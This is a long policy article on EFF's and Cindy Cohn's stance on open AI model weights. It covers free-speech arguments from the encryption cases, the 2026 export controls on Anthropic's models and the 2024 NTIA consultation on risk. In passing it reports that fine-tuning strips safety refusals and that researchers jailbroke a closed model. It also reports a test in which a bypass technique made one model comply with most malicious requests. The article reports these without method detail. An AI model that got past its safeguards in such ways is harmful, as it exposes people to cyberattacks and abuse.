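# Cindy Cohn and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on open-source AI and open model weights

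## Cindy Cohn, EFF and what it means to release an AI model openly

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that has worked on privacy, free speech and innovation in digital technology since 1990. It opposes broad government limits on publishing AI software, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. EFF argues that publishing software is a form of speech, so the First Amendment limits what the government may forbid. It also holds that any restriction should address a demonstrated risk, and that requiring developers to seek permission or prove safety in advance favours large companies over researchers and small firms.

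In 1993 EFF asked Cindy Cohn, a lawyer, to act as lead outside counsel in Bernstein v. Department of Justice, a challenge to export rules that required a doctoral student at Berkeley to get a government licence before posting encryption code online. She became EFF's legal director in 2000 and its executive director in 2015, according to EFF's September 2025 announcement that she would step down. She led the organisation until June 2026. In *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2026), she recalled that the EFF founder John Gilmore telephoned her about the case. She asked whether the student's program blew things up. He said that it kept things secret, and she answered that this sounded like a First Amendment problem. In *A New Chapter in the Fight for Digital Rights*, written when she took over as executive director, Cohn described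 Bernstein as the case that first established computer code as a form of speech.

Her successor, Nicole Ozer, comes from the same circle of civil-liberties lawyers. According to FOSS Force's *After 26 Years at EFF, Cindy Cohn Is Handing Reins*, Ozer spent more than twenty years at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, where she was founding director of the technology programme, and worked with EFF for most of that time.

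### What publishing the weights changes

A language model produces text by arithmetic. Software converts the user's input into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to arrive at a likely continuation. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. Programmers don't write the weights, which are set in training through small adjustments over an enormous number of examples. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran a federal consultation on open models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) similarly defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. The code that runs a model is short by comparison and often already public, so whoever holds the weights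 has, for most practical purposes, the model.

Many developers keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send inputs and receive outputs over the internet. If a developer posts the weights for download instead, anyone who downloads them can change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without new data, they can also shrink it to fit cheaper hardware or merge it with another model. All this typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. NTIA points out that this also makes harmful changes easier, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and whoever removes them can then share the altered copy. Safeguards on closed models can fail too, since users find prompts that get past them and some developers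 sell fine-tuning as a service. But NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer working safeguards overall.

The developer also loses the power to take the model back. A hosting site can delete the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could order a deletion. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received a government order covering two of its closed models and disabled both for every customer in the world. No developer could do that to weights already on other people's machines. Both sides of the policy dispute agree on this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement the company published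 in July 2026 that once weights are released "they cannot be withdrawn".

Finally, people who hold the weights can run the model privately, on their own computer or a rented one, and the developer never sees what they type. Hospitals and banks value this because they can use the model without sending anyone their records, but it also means nobody is watching for misuse. NTIA notes that the largest and most heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, because few people own the hardware, so legal demands to take a model down are more effective against them than against a small model that fits on a laptop. Large-scale use of a model is therefore somewhat easier to stop, even though the released file cannot be recalled.

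### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps other parts private. The best-known current example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its debut in July 2026 alarmed Silicon Valley because it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Open-weight models account for around 80 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that matches requests to models, according to Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026).

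Anthropic's Claude Fable models are closed. Users can reach them only through services run by Anthropic or its partners, and Anthropic can monitor use, refuse customers or withdraw the models.

Open-source AI requires more than downloadable weights. The developer must release enough of the code, the weights and information about the training data, under free enough terms, for others to study the model, change it and share the result. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, meet this standard because the institute published the training data and training code along with the weights. Many models that people call open source do not meet it. Meta released the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023 with the code to run it, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to the licence, according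 to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI*. A researcher with only the weights can test what a model does but cannot check what it was trained on. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls for models that are open in the fuller sense.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI openness into computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's), and a developer can open one of these while closing the rest. NTIA also treats openness as a spectrum. A developer may give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages to find problems before widening access, or publish a basic model and sell a closed product built on it. Some publish weights under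 licences that forbid certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce. When EFF and its allies write about "open models", they rarely say which of these arrangements they mean. Their legal concern, however, is mostly about weights, because a government would try to stop those from circulating.

### Three kinds of restriction

Governments have three main ways to limit the release of a model, and EFF's arguments do not bear equally on all of them.

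An export control requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign nationals. This was the rule in Bernstein, and the American government used the same power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to the newsletter rokosbas' *The Government Flips The Switch*. A company with a closed model can in principle obey such a rule by screening its customers, although Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time and shut the models down instead. Anyone, including foreigners, can download weights posted on a public website, so a developer subject to such a rule would in practice need an export licence to publish them.

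A government can also explicitly require permission before release, whether or not the model crosses a border. If what is released counts as speech, lawyers call this a prior restraint, and American courts are especially suspicious of it. The United States has no such requirement for AI models, but it has a voluntary review under an executive order of 2 June 2026. In the EFF article *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) describe it as a system that encourages companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before releasing them. How voluntary the review is remains debatable. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the word in quotation marks in *License to model* (2026), because the government could immediately impose export controls on a company that declined. Amodei has gone further and called for mandatory safety testing before the release of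 any model. Such testing is a greater burden on open releases, because a developer who finds a fault in a closed model after launch can still repair or withdraw it.

Duties and liability work less directly. Developers remain free to publish, but obligations, or penalties if something goes wrong, may make publishing unattractive. The standard example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes the bill as requiring developers of powerful models, and the firms that supply computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against critical harms. In EFF's *S.B. 1047* (2024), a letter to that committee, Hayley Tsukayama replied that developers can take steps to make a model safe but cannot control what people do with it afterwards. She did not mention open-weight models, but her point applies most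 strongly to them because their developers can neither see misuse nor stop it.

In 2026, after Kimi appeared, the Trump administration considered banning American companies from running Chinese-made models, Reason reports. Such a ban would restrict a model's users, not its publisher. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was by then the only leading American developer that had declined to sign an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Amodei still opposed the ban, arguing that it would do nothing about misuse because the people likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

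### Who has spoken for EFF

EFF and its staff have intervened on AI models, or on the government's treatment of the companies that make them, on these occasions:

- October 2023: Corynne McSherry, an EFF lawyer, signs Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*.
- 25 March 2024: EFF joins 22 other organisations and 24 academics in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024).
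- 26 March 2024: Tsukayama, then EFF's associate director of legislative activism, writes to the California senate on SB 1047, taking the position "support if amended".
- Early 2026: EFF and other civil-liberties groups file an amicus brief (an outsider's submission to a court) against the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic.
- 18 June 2026: EFF files a further brief in Anthropic v. Department of War, and Tori Noble and McSherry publish their article against export controls on Anthropic's models.

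Of these, only the Mozilla statement and the letter to the Commerce Department address openly released models by name, and EFF wrote neither alone. The Mozilla statement is brief and general. Its signatories accept that open models carry risks and say they hold different views on how developers should release open-source AI, so by signing it McSherry endorsed a general direction more than a specific policy. The Commerce letter is more specific. Its signatories object to broad export controls on weights and raise the constitutional problem in a footnote that cites Bernstein. But the two contacts it lists work for Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, and EFF's fellow signatories range from Creative Commons to the free-market R Street Institute. The letter is therefore good evidence of what EFF was willing to endorse jointly, but weaker evidence of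 how it would argue the case alone.

The documents that EFF staff wrote themselves address a slightly different issue. In both court briefs, EFF argued that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. In their article, Noble and McSherry write more generally that EFF has long opposed efforts to restrict the publication of non-classified software, and they extend that reasoning to AI models. But the models they were defending were closed. They do not apply their argument to downloadable weights, though doing so would be a short step, since the argument is about protecting publication.

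Cohn signed none of these documents. She is not among the 82 people whom Mozilla lists first among its statement's 1,821 signatories, and the article on export controls appeared after she had left EFF. She has mostly talked about other aspects of AI. In a September 2025 interview with WIRED, she discussed AI hype, the unpredictable ways in which AI systems fail, and copyright, but not open weights. Her farewell post for EFF has one line on AI: "the rise of AI is supercharging problems we've fought against for years". The problems she had just listed were mainly surveillance, along with bad patents and overreaching copyright and computer-crime law.

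In her conversation with Hendrix, too, AI came up in connection with surveillance. Cohn said that the government can now do far more with metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where, than it could after the attacks of September 2001. She also explained the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which information that people give to a bank or an internet company generally gets weaker constitutional protection from searches. She did not make the related argument for open weights, that someone who runs a model at home gives nothing to a third party.

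In the interviews, letters and farewell post described here, Cohn makes no direct statement about publishing model weights. She may have said more in EFF's podcast *How to Fix the Internet*, which she co-hosted, or in her memoir *Privacy's Defender*, which MIT Press published in March 2026. Her contribution to EFF's position on model weights is the encryption case, which her colleagues and their allies have applied to AI.

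## Are model weights speech? The encryption cases and AI export controls

EFF's lawyers base their constitutional defence of AI models on the encryption cases of the 1990s. Noble and McSherry head that part of their June 2026 article "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", and the signatories of the joint letter to the Commerce Department cite the same cases. Neither document spells out the reasoning in full. Applied to published weights, it runs like this:

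1. Source code expresses ideas, so the First Amendment protects it.
2. A rule that makes people get a licence before publishing protected expression is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow.
3. Model weights resemble source code in the respect that earned source code its protection.
4. The government must therefore meet First Amendment standards before it controls the publication of weights.

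The encryption cases firmly support the claim about source code, give weaker support to the claim about licensing, and do not mention weights.

### What the courts decided about encryption

Daniel Bernstein, the student whom Cohn represented, called his encryption algorithm Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and wrote it out as source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department before sharing either, and he sued after the department refused permission for both, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

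The district court ruled for him. It held that the paper and the source code were speech, and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Source code was speech, it reasoned, because a programming language conveys ideas as mathematical or musical notation does. The court extended this to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer produces from source code to run it, reasoning that the object program still contains the text of the source.

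In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but more narrowly. The decision covered only source code and expressly left object code undecided. The judges wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did, because anyone could turn it into working encryption software. The panel answered that source code is "not meant solely for the computer", since programmers also write it for other people to analyse. It did not say how much function would outweigh the expression.

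That panel opinion has no legal force today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to the government's request for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. According to Rozenshtein, the government then settled with Bernstein before those judges could rule, leaving him free to post the paper and the code.

The Sixth Circuit took up the same question in Junger v. Daley (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". That holding still stands, and it binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export rules, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider a newer version of them.

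A year later, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covers source code, in this case a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and burdened speech only incidentally. So neither of the surviving appellate rulings on source code overturned a restriction on publishing it. The only appellate opinion in this group that treated a licensing requirement for software as a prior restraint is Bernstein, which was withdrawn, so other judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Rozenshtein therefore thinks "code is speech" is a poor summary of the law. He reads Bernstein to mean only that something can be speech even if it is code.

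### How much EFF claims for AI

EFF and its allies have been careful about extending these cases. Their joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, says only that heavy-handed restrictions on weights "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Footnote 15 cites the encryption cases and says that courts "may find" that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment, and that the government has not justified restricting "scientific speech". The citation notes that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the same federal consultation, states without qualification that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models.

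Noble and McSherry, writing for EFF alone two years later, hedge as the letter does, so the letter's caution may not be only a way to keep its many signatories on board. They accept that AI models "raise new questions" and that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. They argue that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. If they are right, the government has to justify its rules in court, and it might succeed.

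### The case against treating weights as speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his article in reply to the joint letter. He argues that courts protected source code because people use it to explain ideas, whereas weights work as instructions to a machine. He prints the code for a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can learn nothing from reading the weights, and a real model has billions of them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the litigation risks of AI licensing, similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

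One reply is that researchers learn from weights, using software to trace how a model arrives at an answer or test what happens when they alter part of it. They can do neither without the file. Rozenshtein anticipates something like this and answers with an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticised the Junger decision. Kerr's argument is that handing someone a padlock is the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If a thing counted as expression whenever people could learn about it by examining it, the First Amendment would cover everything.

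EFF's side needs to explain why weights differ from padlocks. One essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity, so they have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves, with the strictest constitutional protection, though its author concedes that this is contestable. Rozenshtein considers a related idea, that weights are a kind of scientific data, a highly compressed version of the training text. He answers that even if the law protects scientific data, people mostly use weights to run the model and rarely as a description of anything.

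Rozenshtein has the stronger argument on precedent, because the Ninth Circuit panel relied on the fact that people read source code and refused to extend its reasoning to object code. His position is weaker on how people use models. He accepts that a ban on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thinks this seldom matters, because most people use models in the cloud and never need the weights. But cloud access lasts only as long as the provider keeps the service running, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

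### Four test cases

EFF's argument is easiest to make for source code printed in a book. In Junger's case, the government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the electronic version, even though anyone could have typed the printed code back into a computer. Printing model weights would help the argument much less, because billions of numbers would be no easier to understand on paper than in a file. The legal argument depends on whether people can read the material, whatever the medium.

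Compiled programs, which exist as object code, are a harder case than source code. Only the district court in Bernstein called object code speech, and Rozenshtein writes that courts have since avoided repeating what he considers a mistake. Weights look more like object code than source code, but unlike a compiled program they have no readable original, which helps EFF. If the government bans a compiled program, its author can still publish the source, so the ideas still circulate. A developer whose weights are banned can publish the training code and data, but nobody can tell from those exactly what the model learned without training it again. A sceptic could answer that this confirms weights are not speech, because nobody wrote the numbers to communicate anything.

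Much therefore depends on what the government is trying to restrict when it regulates a downloadable weight file. If a court decided that the file was speech but that an export rule was aimed at its use in cyberattacks, it might follow Corley and ask only whether the rule served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdened speech no more than necessary. EFF could then lose the case even though the court had agreed that weights are speech. A rule that singled out models for the opinions they produce would be much harder to defend.

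Customers who pay for access to a closed model receive only its answers, so any speech claim has to rest on those answers or on the choices that shaped them. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* counters that a model's output is hardly a message from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle when everyone at OpenAI disagrees. But the article accepts that AI systems, including their weights, have some First Amendment dimension.

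### What export law says about published software

Developers who post weights publicly may not need the First Amendment, because the export rules already exempt most published software. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's main export rules, excludes unclassified software once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* still had that wording in August 2026. *Publicly Available*, a guide to the rule from the American physics laboratory SLAC, states that posting on a public website counts. The rule should therefore exempt weights that anyone may download and pass on, but not weights shared only with vetted researchers.

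The exemption reflects First Amendment values of free access to information, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. But it is only a regulation, and the Commerce Department can write exceptions into it. In 2020 the department added one for files that let a machine make a gun, so those files stayed under export control even when someone posted them online. People mostly feed both those files and model weights to machines, a similarity that is awkward for EFF.

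The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export control list and set new limits on chip exports. It exempted models whose weights were already public, so it never included the broad export controls on open weights that the joint letter warned against. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, compares this approach to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

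### The controls on Mythos and Fable

Thirteen months later, the government used export law against closed AI models anyway. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a licence order that led Anthropic to shut both down.

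The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them too.

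The legal basis was shaky. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence from then on. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreign nationals from every country. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a customer who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on a large number of Fable's answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

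EFF objected within a week. Noble and McSherry mistakenly call the measure, a letter from the department, an executive order, but their criticisms don't depend on that. They argue that Mythos was not uniquely dangerous, that the government had not restricted comparable models, and that the controls kept defenders from using the best tools to find flaws before attackers did. On speech, they argue that people need access to tools like these to express themselves, and that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties raised a similar point in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026), which asked the department what standard it had applied and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

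The controls ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, 9to5Mac reports. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. On 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the controls, a company called Legion Legaltech had sued over them, arguing among other things that the models are "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects.

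The episode matters for open weights mainly because it showed that officials will impose a licence requirement on an AI model overnight, by private letter and without published criteria. It did not settle whether they could stop someone from publishing weights. Anthropic's best argument, that customers never receive the model itself, would not help a developer who posts the whole model for download. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably does count as releasing technology. Such a developer would have to rely on the exemption for published software, which covers only software that is already public, so a letter that arrived before the release might rule it out. The developer would then depend heavily on the First Amendment argument, which no court has tested on those facts.

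EFF's amicus brief in Anthropic v. Department of War doesn't test whether model weights are speech either. The case is about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened the company's business with the government and its contractors. In EFF's retaliation argument, the protected speech is Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon's demands. That argument doesn't depend on what the company sells, so the preliminary injunction Anthropic won earlier in the case doesn't help answer the question about weights.

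### Licensing with safeguards for speech

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that by October 2026 the federal government had a framework for AI models that amounted to de facto licensing. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

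Courts have defined such protections in other fields. Freedman v. Maryland (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the board must decide quickly, that it must go to court itself and prove its case if it wanted to ban a film, and that a judge must rule promptly. The June letter would have failed these standards because it took effect at once and Anthropic had to negotiate its way out.

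EFF could object that Vagle's approach, even if fair, is still a licensing system in which developers would have to wait for permission to publish. A judge reviewing classified evidence about a model might defer to the government, and the process would take time and money that large companies can spare more easily than small developers. Supporters of control worry instead that a missed deadline could not be undone. When a film board misses its deadline, the state can still prosecute after the cinema shows the film, but a dangerous model's weights would stay public permanently if an agency missed its deadline. Officials would therefore press for longer deadlines than the Supreme Court allowed for films.

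## Do open weights add risk? The 2024 federal consultation and the evidence since

How much restriction the government can justify depends partly on how much danger open weights add. The Commerce Department asked the public about this in 2024, after President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told it to consult on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples included models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, and models that automate cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

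NTIA published its request for comment in February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to reply. It received 332 comments.

### The letter EFF signed

EFF's known contribution is its signature on the joint letter of 25 March, which Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Many signatories planned to send longer comments of their own, but EFF's signature on the letter does not mean it endorsed those comments.

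The signatories say open models help small firms and researchers, let outsiders check AI systems for discrimination, and speed up independent work on safety. They ask the government to base policy on "clear evidence of marginal risks", meaning the risks that open models add to those of closed models and older technology. As part of this, they want better measures of risk than the computing power used in training, since nobody had shown that computing power reliably predicts harm.

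Finally, they argue that remedies should fit specific harms. They would rather the government enforce civil-rights and unfair-trade law than restrict general-purpose software, and a footnote gives the example of screening customers who buy biological sequences. Such screening applies when someone tries to turn information into a physical weapon, whichever model the information came from. They also argue that broad export controls could slow research, might not work and might be unconstitutional.

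The letter's signatories also concede, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial". They accept that openness may make some risks worse, so they can't object to every restriction on principle, but they don't say how large a marginal risk would justify one. Because they ask for clear evidence first, the government would have to prove the danger, and developers could publish in the meantime.

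### Marginal risk as a comparison

Marginal risk is the difference between the expected harm if a developer releases the weights and the expected harm if it does not. In a separate filing, Stanford HAI (2024) described it as the increase in risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines.

The signatories give the example of a propagandist who wants ten thousand fake photographs. Making them in Photoshop might take months. A closed image generator such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 might take only days, although it would refuse some requests. An open model would be about as fast and would not refuse. Its marginal risk is therefore only the harm that comes from avoiding those refusals, because the propagandist could have had the speed anyway. Even that advantage matters only if a shortage of pictures was holding the campaign back. The letter cites research by Sayash Kapoor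 and Arvind Narayanan, two of its signatories, who argue that the cost of making disinformation is not the bottleneck, because getting it in front of people is harder.

On this example, NTIA found commenters divided over whether a flood of cheap content would overwhelm the platforms' moderators. In one of the best-known cases of the period, voters in New Hampshire received calls in January 2024 in a fake Joe Biden voice, which someone had made with a proprietary voice-cloning model rather than an open one.

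NTIA made the same comparison for sexual abuse imagery and reached a very different conclusion. It found that open models had increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without the subject's consent. Before generative AI, making a realistic fake took skill and a lot of time. Closed services can block requests for these images, but they don't always do so. The fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. With an open image model, people can make unlimited numbers of such images at little or no cost.

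NTIA's main example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator with 860 million parameters, far below the executive order's threshold. So the clearest evidence of added risk concerned models too small for the consultation to cover, and a rule aimed only at the largest models would have missed them. This supports the signatories' doubts about using size or computing power to judge danger, but it also means that marginal risk is not always small.

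### A rising baseline and late evidence

NTIA's version of the test, unlike the letter's, also compares the risk from a new open model with the risk from open models that people have already downloaded. If the new model adds no further risk, restricting it would achieve little.

That is sensible for any single release but can mislead over a series of them. If open models always stay one step behind closed ones, each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last and no more capable than a closed model already on sale, so its marginal risk looks small. But after ten such releases, anyone can download a model ten steps more capable than before. NTIA guards against part of this problem. It warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and says the government should manage the risks of both kinds.

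The baseline also depends on who can use the closed model. For example, only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos 5. A downloadable model with the same capabilities would be available to everyone, so its marginal risk could be large even though a closed equivalent already existed. An open model should be compared with what a malicious user can get from closed models, given that their developers refuse some requests and ban some accounts.

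Timing is a harder problem for the letter. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model had been released. Waiting for clear evidence works well when the government can correct a mistake afterwards, but nobody can recall published weights.

NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warning. If open models tend to match closed ones after some delay, tests on today's closed models indicate what people will be able to download later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway", and commenters in 2024 disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which makes open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to between eight and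 ten months for GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

### What NTIA concluded

In July 2024, NTIA reported that there was not enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It therefore recommended no restrictions for the time being and a monitoring programme, with the option to restrict some future models.

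EFF and its allies got much of what they had asked for. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its framework and cited their letter in support, but Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce had also asked for it, as had the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was worried about biological models. People who disagree about open weights can agree on marginal risk because it specifies only what to compare.

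Under NTIA's plan, the government would first collect evidence, including from audits of the most capable closed models. It would then evaluate that evidence by measuring the gap between closed and open models and comparing indicators of risk with thresholds set in advance. Finally, if the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed their marginal benefits, it would act by restricting access to models or by other means.

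A grid in an appendix shows how this might work for a model that helps people make weapons. Officials would ask how much expertise a user still needs and how hard the materials are to get. If the user needs a specialised doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, the suggested response is to do nothing. If an average person could do it with materials from a local shop, officials could consider restricting the model or the materials, or tightening control over how customers fine-tune closed models. NTIA offers the grid only as an illustration, but it comes close to the tailored approach in the letter, since controlling the materials is often an alternative to controlling the weights.

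The plan required skills and staff that the government did not have. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, stayed in the Commerce Department and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

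### Attackers, defenders and "hardly a new feat"

EFF made its own security argument two years after the letter, when Noble and McSherry objected that the 2026 export controls hampered defenders while attackers kept using models that were nearly as good. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, similarly argues that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models whatever the rules.

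Open weights help defenders in some ways. Security teams can run open models privately, which lets them use the models on sensitive data. They can also rehearse against the models that attackers are likely to use. NTIA accepted both benefits but noted that many developers do their most effective defensive work internally.

Critics answer that the developer of an open model gives up the ability to stop an attack. OpenAI told the consultation that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. It said it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. NTIA also noted that these hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones existed.

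Besides removing safeguards, users of open weights can add abilities that the developer left out. The Johns Hopkins centre pointed to Evo, an open model for designing DNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a group of viruses that infect humans. The centre argued that a developer's decision to withhold a capability is not final once the weights are public, though it did not claim that this particular change was dangerous.

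Noble and McSherry's most contestable claim is about how much the new models can do. They called finding and exploiting software flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model, and thought Mythos might be only a modest improvement. They are right that the ability was not new, since by early 2024 researchers had reported closed models finding vulnerabilities in real websites without human help. NTIA cited that work.

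The scale, however, had changed. Techdirt describes a "deluge" of flaws that Mythos found in Microsoft's products. According to company records, Microsoft concentrated on the flaws it rated critical or important and planned to get to the moderate ones eventually; the low-severity ones do not appear in the records. Companies have always ranked flaws this way, but Mythos can chain several bugs together, so a flaw that looks minor by itself may still be useful to an attacker.

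This evidence supports both sides. Microsoft could fix the worst flaws because it had access to the model, as EFF would expect. But anyone with a similar tool can still find the unrepaired flaws, and defenders need time to fix them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, presents this as the central dilemma of AI security, since the same tools serve attackers and defenders.

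Noble and McSherry also say that other developers are already closing the gap with Mythos, so controls on one company's models would achieve little. If they are right about the gap, an open-weight model with similar skills may not be far off either. CEPA assumes that attackers will eventually have these capabilities but doesn't address how soon. A delay of even a few months could give defenders time to repair the most serious flaws first.

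### Tests and misuse since 2025

In September 2025, CAISI published the year's most detailed government test of open-weight models. The test compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more cybersecurity and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

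These results don't measure marginal risk. The closed American models were better at the cyber tasks, so on ability alone DeepSeek added nothing new. The difference in safeguards is large, but the American group included an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so CAISI was comparing developers from two countries, not open release with closed. CAISI also tested the models after DeepSeek had published them, which is the delay NTIA had worried about. But because the weights were public, CAISI could test them without DeepSeek's cooperation.

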